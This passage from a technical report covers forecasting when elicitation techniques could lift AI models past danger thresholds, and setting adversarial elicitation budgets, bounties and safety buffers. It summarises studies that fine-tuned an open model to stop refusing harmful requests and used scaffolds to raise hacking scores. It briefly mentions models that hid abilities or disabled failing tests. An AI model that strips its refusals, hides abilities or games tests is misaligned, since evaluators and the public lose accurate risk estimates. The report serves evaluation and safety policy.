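| Cauchy | 3.6% |
| Scale-free prior on the odds | 48% |

Student's t and the Cauchy distribution are bell-shaped like the normal but have heavier tails. The last row applies the rule that Sandberg and colleagues used for an unknown scale, but with odds instead of levels. The odds are 0.72 at 42% and 1.5 at 60%, so the chance of exceeding 60% is 0.72/1.5, or about 48%.

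The scale-free prior is also too vague for most decisions. Suppose a developer requires safeguards unless the chance of crossing 60% is below 5%. A model would then avoid safeguards only if its odds at the fitted ceiling were below 0.075, which means a plateau below 7%. The prior also has no time limit, so it gives the same 48% chance for next week as for the next decade.

### Error bars from past misses

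A forecaster can measure how far similar forecasts have missed in the past, instead of choosing a tail by judgement. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. They used *hindcasting*, which means making a forecast from only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened. They repeated this for every possible starting year, usually with six years of data, and obtained more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

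In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If $m$ is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and $\hat K$ is the estimated size of a typical shock, the expected squared error $\tau$ years ahead is

$$\hat K^2\,\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau$ term comes from future shocks, and the $\tau^2/m$ term from error in the estimated trend. The fraction allows for error in $\hat K$. With $m = 5$, the typical miss is about 1.5 times $\hat K$ after one year, 4.5 times after five years and 14 times after 20. The errors follow a Student's t distribution with $m - 1$ degrees of freedom, so here a shorter record gives heavier tails.

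Squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice as large as this formula predicted, apparently because a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this carry-over. Its average value in the individual cost records was 0.25, which still predicted errors that were too small, so they chose 0.63 to match the hindcasts. With the extended model, they estimated about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

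Some of the technologies changed trend abruptly, which the model does not represent. The hindcasts still include the forecast errors these changes caused, so the error bars allow for them. This makes the approach attractive for estimating ceilings, because an evaluator would not need a theory of why new techniques appear.

However, the published error bars don't carry over to plateaus. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, which are the closest equivalent to a plateau. An evaluator would need a new record of past plateaus, with the gap in log-odds between each fitted ceiling and the best ceiling anyone reached with the same weights over the following year.

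If a new plateau is comparable to $n$ old ones, its gap has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of being larger than all of theirs. With three past plateaus, the next gap has a 25% chance of exceeding a bound set at the largest past gap. Lowering this chance to 5% takes 19 plateaus, and lowering it to 1% takes 99. Even with that many plateaus, the bound may be too high to be useful. GPT-4o's jump from 51% to 92% on the InterCode hacking puzzles was 2.4 in log-odds. If one of the 19 gaps were that large, the upper bound for a fitted ceiling of 42% would be at least 89%.

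### A technique-arrival model

Hindcast error bars combine how often new techniques arrive with how much each one adds. A *technique-arrival model* separates the two. It assumes that successful techniques arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, a pattern called a *Poisson process*. The probability of exactly $n$ arrivals in $t$ years is then

$$P(N = n) = \frac{e^{-\lambda t}(\lambda t)^n}{n!}$$

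Each arrival adds a random jump $J_i$ to the log-odds of the ceiling:

$$\ell(A^*) = \ell(A_1) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i$$

A simple choice is to draw jump sizes from an exponential distribution with mean $\beta$, which makes small jumps common and large ones rare. The chance that a single jump exceeds $x$ is $e^{-x/\beta}$. Techniques that fail to raise the ceiling don't count as arrivals.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 a year, or one success every two years on average, and the mean jump is 1. The table gives the chance of crossing 60% within a year.

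| Successful techniques | Probability | Chance that the jumps exceed 0.73 in total | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 30.3% | 48% | 14.6% |
| Two | 7.6% | 83% | 6.3% |
| Three or more | 1.4% | 97% | 1.4% |

The total is about 22%, although the expected wait for a new technique is two years and the most likely outcome is no change.

The 48% for a single jump matches the figure from the scale-free prior because an exponential jump with mean 1 in log-odds is equivalent to that prior on the odds. The arrival model keeps the heavy tail but also accounts for the chance that no new technique arrives, so its forecast depends on the time horizon. The chance of crossing is about 12% within six months and 41% within two years.

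Separate arrival rates can represent different kinds of access. Suppose new prompts and scaffolds account for 0.3 successes a year and light further training for 0.2. Someone who can only send prompts has a 14% chance of crossing the threshold within a year, while someone with the weights has the full 22% chance.

A mean jump of 1 is in line with the average of three earlier cases. The jumps were 2.4 for the InterCode scaffold, 0.4 for the precision fix that raised a training recipe's fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, and 0.2 for BroRL's gain on coding problems. These cases are a poor sample. Performance with InterCode's old scaffold had not levelled off, the other two involved further training, and all three attracted attention because they worked.

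Perfect scores are another difficulty, because a score of 100% has infinite log-odds. Li and Shi's revising strategy, for example, went from 13 of 15 programming tasks to all 15. A common correction adds half a success and half a failure to each result, which makes that jump 1.7 in log-odds.

### Arrival rate and jump size

The next table varies both assumptions, keeping the ceiling at 42%, the threshold at 60% and the period at one year.

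| Arrivals a year | Mean jump 0.25 | Mean jump 0.5 | Mean jump 1 | Mean jump 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 6% | 12% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 13% | 22% | 30% |
| 1 | 10% | 26% | 41% | 51% |
| 2 | 26% | 50% | 67% | 77% |

In the example, doubling the arrival rate raises the chance from 22% to 41%, while doubling the mean jump raises it only to 30%. Increasing the jump size further soon has little effect, because jumps matter only if a technique arrives, and at 0.5 arrivals a year the chance of that is 39%.

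Jump size matters more than arrival rate when typical jumps are much smaller than the gap to the threshold. With a mean jump of 0.25, doubling the jump size raises the chance of crossing from 4% to 13%, whereas doubling the arrival rate raises it to 10%. Evaluators whose model is close to a threshold should therefore focus on estimating the arrival rate, and those whose model is far below should also examine the largest past jumps.

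The chance of reaching a threshold depends on how large and how frequent jumps are, not only on average progress. This is clearest for a threshold of 90%, which requires a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. One jump every four years with a mean size of 2 and two jumps a year with a mean size of 0.25 both add 0.5 a year on average, so a forecaster can't distinguish them from average progress alone. But the chance of reaching 90% within a year is 7% in the first case and 0.4% in the second.

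### Forecasting interest rates with future breaks

Economists have a similar problem with *structural breaks*, abrupt changes in the process that generates a time series, such as a new monetary policy. A forecaster who fits a model to data since the last break implicitly assumes that there won't be another.

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, dropped that assumption. Their model divides the past into regimes, each with its own parameters, and treats those parameters as draws from a common distribution. It uses the past regimes to estimate that distribution and how long regimes last. For each future month, the model calculates the chance that a new regime has begun and draws the new regime's parameters from the common distribution. The forecast averages over these possibilities.

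They tested it on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. Data from July 1947 to December 1997 contained six breaks, or about 0.12 a year. If that rate held, a five-year forecast would have a 45% chance of including at least one break. They then forecast the next 60 months. The typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.00 to 2.06 for three standard methods that did not allow for new breaks.

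Most of the advantage came after 2000, when the rate fell sharply. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate was in the outer tenth of the model's predicted range two thirds of the time when the model assumed no new breaks, and never when it allowed for them.

All 60 forecasts start from December 1997 and cover a single episode, so the test is narrower than it might seem. If the rate had not changed, allowing for breaks would mostly have made the forecasts vaguer. Pesaran and colleagues also found that most of their prior assumptions made little difference. The exception was how much variation the prior allowed between regimes. If it allowed too little, new regimes came out close to the average of the old ones. The equivalent problem in the arrival model is a mean jump that is too small.

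A more basic difference is that their series contained six past breaks to learn from. An evaluator with a single plateau has none, and must estimate the rate and size of jumps from other models and benchmarks.

### Borrowing from other technologies

Sood and colleagues' step-and-wait model pools data across technologies. It gives each technology its own typical step size and typical wait, both drawn from distributions shared by all technologies. The forecast for a technology with a long record depends mostly on that record, while the forecast for a new one depends mostly on the records of the others.

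In simplified form, with no other information about the technology, the expected wait after $n$ observed waits $T_1, \dots, T_n$ is

$$\frac{w\,\bar T + \sum_{i=1}^{n} T_i}{w + n}$$

Here $\bar T$ is the average wait across technologies and $w$ is the number of observations the average counts as. Suppose $\bar T$ is 4.5 years and $w$ is 2. With no observed waits, the expected wait is 4.5 years. After three waits of one year each, it is $(9 + 3)/5$, or 2.4 years. An evaluator could pool benchmarks in the same way, so that one early success on a hacking test would raise the estimated rate for that test without fully determining it.

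The arrival model is a special case of the step-and-wait model. Sood and colleagues model steps and waits with gamma distributions, which include the exponential distribution. Their more general version also lets step sizes depend on waits. For a given technology, longer waits tended to precede slightly larger steps, whereas the arrival model assumes the two are unrelated.

Adding information about each technology, such as its year of introduction and number of competitors, reduced the median forecast error from 0.20 to 0.13 on a logarithmic scale, although the median percentage error rose from 5% to 7%.

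Evaluators can't use the forecasts in the same form, however. The step-and-wait model predicts that the next step will have its expected size and occur after its expected wait. In the example above, the expected wait is two years, so the model would forecast a ceiling of 42% for the next 12 months. That forecast may well minimise the typical error, but it leaves out the 22% chance of crossing the threshold.

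### Letting a neural network learn the breaks

Lee and colleagues nearly built an arrival model for training curves, but they excluded artificial training examples in which an improving curve had a break still to come.

A rough calculation shows why the network's designers restricted the training examples. Each improving curve with breaks has one, two or three, chosen at random. If the breaks and the end of the visible data were placed uniformly at random along the curve, 64% of these examples would have at least one break after the visible data ends. A network trained on them would predict further breaks most of the time, only because of how its designers built the curves.

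Allowing for future breaks would therefore require deciding how common they should be. Readers of a forecast can see that decision in an arrival model, as the value of $\lambda$, but are unlikely to notice it in a trained network, where it is part of the training data.

### Too few events, and too much freedom

The main objection to the arrival model is that nobody knows the arrival rate $\lambda$. The record of overturned plateaus is compatible with rates from a few per cent to more than 50% a year. In the running example, 0.1 arrivals a year gives a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, and 0.9 gives 37%. Jump sizes are uncertain too. If they follow an exponential distribution, the standard error of their estimated mean is the mean divided by the square root of the number of jumps, so even four unbiased observations would leave a standard error of 50% of the mean.

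Averaging over this uncertainty hides it. If rates of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally likely, the average chance of crossing is 21%, almost the same as for a known rate of 0.5. A developer who wants to release a model could argue for the lower rate and a critic for the higher one, and the formula would make both estimates look precise.

One way to limit this freedom is to work backwards from the decision. If the developer will accept at most a 5% chance of crossing 60% within a year, and the mean jump is 1, the arrival rate must be below about 0.105 a year. The developer must then defend the claim that successful techniques arrive less than once every nine and a half years. To support that claim with 95% confidence, testers would need to follow plateaus for a combined 29 years or so without seeing a success. This standard is demanding, but outsiders can check whether the developer has met it.

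### A rate that rises

A constant arrival rate may be too low if AI systems do more of the work of finding new techniques. There is already some evidence that stronger models can build better scaffolds for an older model. If the arrival rate starts at 0.5 and doubles over a year, the chance of crossing 60% within that year rises from 22% to 31%. Over three years, annual doubling raises the chance from 56% to 96%. Extrapolating a constant rate is much riskier for a release decision that covers a long period than for one that covers a short period.

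The evidence from technology data is mixed. Sood and colleagues found that more recently introduced technologies improved in larger steps, with shorter waits between them. But they also found smaller steps and longer waits when more technologies competed in a market, so more activity does not always speed up progress on each technology. When Farmer and Lafond based forecasts on up to 16 yearly changes instead of four, the errors shrank about as much as they would if the underlying process were stable. Old data were therefore still useful for forecasting those technologies, but none of those technologies could help design its successor.

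The safest course is to use short forecast periods and often update the estimated rate at which new techniques arrive. Updating it every six months would catch a gradual rise, but a sudden rise would affect decisions before it appeared in the data.

### Techniques that overlap or arrive together

The model adds jumps together, but techniques can overlap, as the precision fix did with the other improvements in ScaleRL. At the opposite extreme from full addition, only the best single technique would count. The chance of crossing a gap $d$ would then be

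$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-\lambda t\, e^{-d/\beta}\right)$$

This gives 21% in the running example, barely below 22%, because two or more arrivals in a year are unlikely. But with two arrivals a year and a mean jump of 0.25, the chance drops from 26% to 10%. Overlap is therefore a serious problem only when a forecast relies on many small improvements adding up.

Techniques can also arrive in clusters. Suppose again that the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If no technique succeeds in a year, the lower rate becomes more plausible, and the chance of crossing a gap of 0.73 in the following year falls from 21% to 15%. If at least one succeeds, the chance of crossing another gap of the same size rises to 33%. So a new scaffold that beats one plateau should make evaluators more cautious about their other plateaus.

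### Testing the model on later techniques

Evaluators can test an arrival model by hindcasting, which is easier here than for most forecasts because the weights of old models stay the same. An evaluator could choose a past date, take models openly released before it, and measure their plateaus using only the methods available at the time. They would estimate $\lambda$ and $\beta$ from techniques published before that date, then forecast how likely each ceiling was to rise by a given amount in the following year. To check the forecast, they would apply the techniques published during that year to the old models.

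The later techniques have to be chosen by a rule fixed in advance, such as including every elicitation method presented at a particular conference. Otherwise, the record will consist mostly of successes. The rule should also exclude any technique that gives part of the task to a newer model.

The choice of score matters because a forecast of no change will often have the smallest median error. A logarithmic score penalises a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the ceiling crosses 60%, the penalty is 1.5 for the arrival model, which gave that outcome a 22% chance, and 42 for the fit with a normal error bar. If it doesn't cross, the penalties are 0.25 and almost zero. The arrival model would have the lower average penalty even if only one plateau in 100 crossed, although a model with a lower arrival rate would then do better still.

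About 40 independent plateaus could distinguish arrival rates of 0.1 and 0.5 a year. With a mean jump of 1 in log-odds, about 5% of plateaus would rise by at least 0.73 at the lower rate and 22% at the higher one. An evaluator who chose the higher rate whenever at least five of the 40 rose that far would be wrong about 5% of the time, whichever rate was true.

In practice the plateaus would not be independent, since one good scaffold could lift ten of them at once. If that were typical, 40 plateaus might provide little more information than four. Farmer and Lafond faced a similar problem because many of their forecasts covered overlapping years of the same technology. They simulated many copies of their whole dataset, ran the same hindcasts on each copy, and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range. An evaluator could do the same with simulated techniques that each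 affect several plateaus.

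## Elicitation budgets set by what an adversary could spend

Besides using an arrival model to allow for better methods, testers can search for them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside groups have reportedly used scaffolding to get stronger cyber performance out of some models than pre-release testing had shown. An *adversarial elicitation budget* is meant to help testers find such improvements first. They base the amount and variety of their effort on what a capable outsider could spend on the model while it is in use.

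### How much an outsider could spend

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the field and access to computing power. Some companies have given rough figures for the strongest attackers. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time.

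A fixed sum buys more computation each year. If the price of a given amount of computation falls by a factor $g$ every year, an outsider who spends $B$ dollars after $T$ years gets as much as a tester could buy today for

$$B \times g^T$$

The table shows the multiplier $g^T$ for some illustrative rates.

| Yearly fall in price | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 | 4 | 8 |
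| 3-fold | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

If costs fall threefold each year and a model is used for two years, matching $1 million that an outsider spends at the end of that period would cost $9 million today. If the outsider spent the $1 million evenly over the two years, matching it would cost only $3.6 million. The difference matters where scores keep rising with effort. At 5 points per doubling, as in AISI's example for cyber tasks, nine times the effort adds about 16 points.

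Prices fall for testers too. If a developer hosts the model and can still change its safeguards, testers can postpone part of the search and repeat it every six months. If the developer plans to publish the weights, testers have to finish the whole search before release.

Few companies say they track these costs. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the published safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company monitors outside factors that change risk, such as attackers' abilities and the falling cost of elicitation. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on that criterion.

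### Changing the method as well as the effort

Even a large elicitation budget can be spent entirely on one method. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) lists five things an attacker could vary: the number of attempts, the number of turns per attempt, the prompt, the agent's workflow, and the model's weights, by training the model on its own successes. In this report's terms, the first two change the effort and the other three change the method.

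They compared this list with seven earlier evaluations, including developers' own reports on o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At most, those evaluations varied the number of attempts or turns. None tried the other three items on the list, so testers had been measuring points along a single returns curve.

Wei and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter open model a budget of eight hours on one H100, a high-end GPU, with no help from stronger models or outside information. Its score on InterCode-CTF rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the computation would cost $24. The exact gain is uncertain because the test set had only 36 tasks, but a serious attacker could afford to spend far more.

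#### Several independent teams

Different teams have different habits, so using several makes it more likely that one will find a better method. If each of five teams has an independent 30% chance, at least one will succeed 83% of the time. That chance is lower if the teams read the same papers and start from the same scaffold.

In March 2025, Palisade Research tried opening the search for elicitation techniques to anyone. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a 48-hour hacking contest with 20 puzzles and $7,500 in prizes. Seven AI agents competed alongside human teams. Some of the agents also entered a much larger contest a week later.

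| Agent | Design effort | First contest (of 20) | Second contest (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 developer-hours | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable | 17 developer-hours | 19 | Did not enter |
| Claude Code, run by Palisade | Ready-made product with a prompt | 19 | 5 |
| React&Plan, run by Palisade | Palisade's own 2024 design | 14 | 2 |

Palisade had outperformed other people's scaffolds with React&Plan, the design behind Turtayev and colleagues' high InterCode score. A few months later, four of the seven agents beat React&Plan by five puzzles. If Palisade had tested in-house with React&Plan alone, it would have reported 14 out of 20.

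The paper doesn't report that the agents all used the same model, so part of the gap could come from the models. The first contest also doesn't show that 17 hours of work is as good as 500, because a score of 19 out of 20 leaves almost no room for a better agent to score higher. CAI did far better than Palisade's agents in the second contest, where about two thirds of the puzzles required agents to contact external machines, which Palisade had not designed its agents to do.

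Recruiting was harder than the low prize suggests. Palisade invited nine security startups, but none agreed to enter. One startup and three individuals came forward on their own.

#### Rewards and a reserve for untried methods

A bounty should pay for beating the current best score by a set margin on tasks the teams haven't seen. Otherwise it will partly reward luck. If 20 teams submit methods that all have a true success rate of 50%, and the sponsor scores each on 100 pass-or-fail tasks, the highest score will be about 59% on average.

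*Best Practice* (2026), which ten governments' testing bodies produced for automated tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends three separate sets of tasks. Testers explore with two to five tasks, then, as a rule of thumb, tune their methods on 70–80% and use the remaining 20–30% once, for the final score. A benchmark of 100 tasks leaves about 25 for the final score, which gives a standard error of 10 points when the success rate is 50%. Reducing the error to 2.5 points takes 400 tasks in the final set. A bounty for five-point improvements therefore needs a much bigger test than most benchmarks provide.

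Prizes also encourage people to tweak the leading method, since that is the surest way to gain a few points. A sponsor could set aside, say, 30% of the budget for methods that nobody has tried on the model, and pay for the work whether or not it succeeds, as long as the team reports the result. AISI already asks its researchers to report negative results. These reports would also add the failures missing from the record of new techniques. Some of the trials should run at full budget, because a method that starts slowly will lose in a small trial.

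Fine-tuning should get part of the reserve wherever testers have access to it. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) tested elicitation techniques on models with deliberately hidden abilities. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task. Testers can also use such models to check a search. If the teams can't recover an ability that the testers know is there, their failure to find one in a new model is only weak evidence that it is absent.

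### Looking for removable causes of failure

Few ways of finding a better elicitation method take less effort than reading failed attempts. Testers can start with METR's distinction between spurious and real failures, then count how many failures each cause explains.

Suppose a model solves 42 of 100 tasks. Of the 58 failures, 20 hit a cap on turns, 12 ended when the model gave up with most of its tokens unused, 6 came from badly formatted commands, and 20 came from a wrong approach. The first three causes look removable and cover 38 tasks. If the testers remove them and the model then solves half of those tasks, its score rises to 61%, above the 60% threshold used in the previous section.

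Rerunning only the failures can overstate this gain, because some will succeed by luck. If each new attempt has a 10% chance of success, 38 reruns would yield about four successes without any fix. A fair comparison reruns the same tasks with and without the fix.

Testers with thousands of transcripts will need a model to sort them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises checking such a model's labels against human labels on a representative sample. Reading transcripts can also reveal scores that overstate capability, such as when a model found the answer online or disabled a failing test.

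### When to stop searching

A developer who can stop searching at any time may stop when the result is convenient, so the stopping rule has to be set before the search begins. If any method takes the model over the danger threshold, the search can end early, because the developer already knows that the model needs safeguards.

Otherwise testers need some measure of how much they have missed. The *Good–Turing estimate*, originally a tool for estimating how often unseen words or species will turn up, provides one. Suppose the teams have made $N = 40$ successful finds, each of which beat the starting score by the required margin, and have sorted them by method. If $N_1 = 5$ of the finds used a method that appears only once, the chance that the next find uses an unseen method is about

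$$\frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{5}{40} = 12.5\%$$

To see why, suppose we remove one of the 40 finds at random. Its method will be missing from the other 39 only if it was one of the five finds whose method was used only once. The chance of that is 5 in 40.

The estimate is rough with so few finds. If $N_2$ is the number of methods seen exactly twice, a standard approximation for the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{N_1\left(1 - \frac{N_1}{N}\right) + 2N_2}$$

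With $N_2 = 4$, this is about 9 points. The answer also depends on how finely testers divide up methods. If they count every new prompt wording as a separate method, they will get many more one-offs, so they should settle the categories before they see the results.

A sponsor might stop elicitation after spending the full adversarial budget if the estimate is below 5% and no removable cause explains more than 5% of the remaining failures. The teams in the example above would have to continue.

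The check covers only methods these teams could find now. In 2021, teams could have reached an estimate near zero without any of them trying chain-of-thought prompting, which appeared the following year. The estimate also covers only how often new methods turn up, not how much they would add.

If the search finds nothing, the formula can't be used. Thirty unsuccessful methods in a row would rule out a success rate above about 10% per method, with 95% confidence, if the outcomes are independent. This gives limited reassurance about a popular model, because if 100 outsiders each try a method with a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%.

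### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

The most expensive attacker in a published study of this kind is probably the one that Wallace and colleagues simulated before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models. They assumed that the attacker had technical expertise and could collect specialised data, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, first to stop refusing harmful requests and then to do as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

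In biology, the training raised scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. The tuned model still scored lower than OpenAI's o3 on every internal test but one, where it scored one point higher. OpenAI had placed o3 below its High threshold. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the tuned model did about as well as o3 on average.

In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and kept a harder, professional-level set for the final score, where the improvement was within the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers also tried training on a stronger model's successful runs and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but neither added more than four points.

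Several different methods produced little improvement, which is some evidence that the model itself is limited. The failed attempts make this less certain, because the model often managed its time badly, stopped too soon or mishandled its tools, and a better scaffold might fix some of these problems. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and list this among the reasons they may have underestimated the model. The attacker they imagined had a great deal of money, but they put most of their effort into one family of methods.

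They also fitted a curve to the share of professional-level puzzles the model solved within a given number of attempts, and estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. This estimate applies only to repeated sampling, and a better method could reach the same score in far fewer attempts.

### Safety buffers

Even a thorough search misses elicitation techniques that are invented later. A *safety buffer* allows for them by having the developer add safeguards when a model reaches some level below the danger threshold. A better search leaves less for the buffer to cover.

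The arrival model can suggest how large a margin to leave. Suppose again that the danger threshold is 60%, that one technique succeeds every two years on average, and that the developer accepts a 5% chance of crossing the threshold within a year. If the mean jump is 0.25 in log-odds, the developer should act once the fitted ceiling reaches 44%. The action level drops to 29% for a mean jump of 0.5 and to 10% for a mean jump of 1. Nobody knows the mean jump well enough to choose between these figures. Davidson and colleagues suggest tracking how the compute-equivalent gain of the best techniques grows over time, partly to help set such margins.

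#### What company policies say about size

Anthropic's early policy set a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin measured by growth in the scale of training. In an October 2024 review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. It also wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some of its tests had left out basic elicitation, such as chain-of-thought prompting.

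A sixfold margin is small if it also has to cover new techniques. Some techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey produced gains large enough to use up the whole margin on at least one benchmark.

More recent policies tend to describe margins in words. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Google uses predefined alert thresholds to keep a "sufficient safety buffer" before deployment. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy calls for strong arguments that a model is safe, because the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Without a fixed threshold score, a company can't measure a numerical buffer. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the updated policies of five leading companies still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

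The December 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues shows a gap between testing what attackers can do now and allowing for what they might do later:

| Criterion | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation matches realistic attackers | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| Policy accounts for improvements after training | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven companies at 10% or less |

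Microsoft earned its score on the second criterion by committing to re-evaluate models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice. Their assessment also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and the changes OpenAI began in August.

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, which worked like a buffer of unspecified size.

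### Cost and false alarms

A full adversarial search could cost millions of dollars, which few outside testers have, but much of it is cheap. Reviewing past failures requires no new runs, and Wei and colleagues got a large improvement from eight GPU-hours. Prize money understates the cost of a bounty because the teams pay for their own work. At an assumed $100 an hour, CAI's 500 hours come to $50,000, nearly seven times the prize pool. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which practices a tester with little money should put first. It seems sensible to start with failure analysis, then run a small outside contest, and fine-tune only models that come near a threshold.

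Buffers also produce false alarms. In the running example, a model with a fitted ceiling of 42% has a 22% chance of crossing 60% within a year. If the developer adds safeguards, there is a 78% chance that they will prove unnecessary that year. They are still worthwhile if the harm from a crossing without them would be more than about 4.5 times their cost. Constantin reports, for example, that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

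#### Scores that depend on feedback

A search that selects for the highest score will favour methods that exploit feedback, and those methods' scores may overstate what an attacker could do. Wei and colleagues distinguish situations where an attacker can retry from the same starting point after each failure from those where a failed attempt changes the target, for example by locking an account. In the second case, the attacker may get only one good try.

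Feedback and retries are realistic in the first case but misleading in the second. Testers can report one score with unlimited attempts and another for a single attempt without feedback, and compare each with the threats it fits. Wallace and colleagues likewise say that their 367 attempts might be practical in an isolated copy of a system, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live one.

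#### Weights that a developer cannot recall

A developer that retests a hosted model can justify a modest buffer, because it can respond when a new technique appears. Once the weights are public, later techniques can be used on any copy, so the buffer has to last for as long as anyone might use the model.

Over five years, the arrival model with a mean jump of 1 would allow release only if the fitted ceiling were below about 0.2%, so a developer who planned for jumps that large could hardly release anything. With a mean jump of 0.25, the limit would be 21%.

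OpenAI responded by giving more weight to marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people can already do with other models. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training. Marginal risk is a reasonable way to judge one release, because a new scaffold will often work on rival models too, but it is less reassuring for a series of releases. Wallace and colleagues warn that each model could add only a little to the last while the series as a whole takes open models past a dangerous level, and they recommend assessing absolute risk too.
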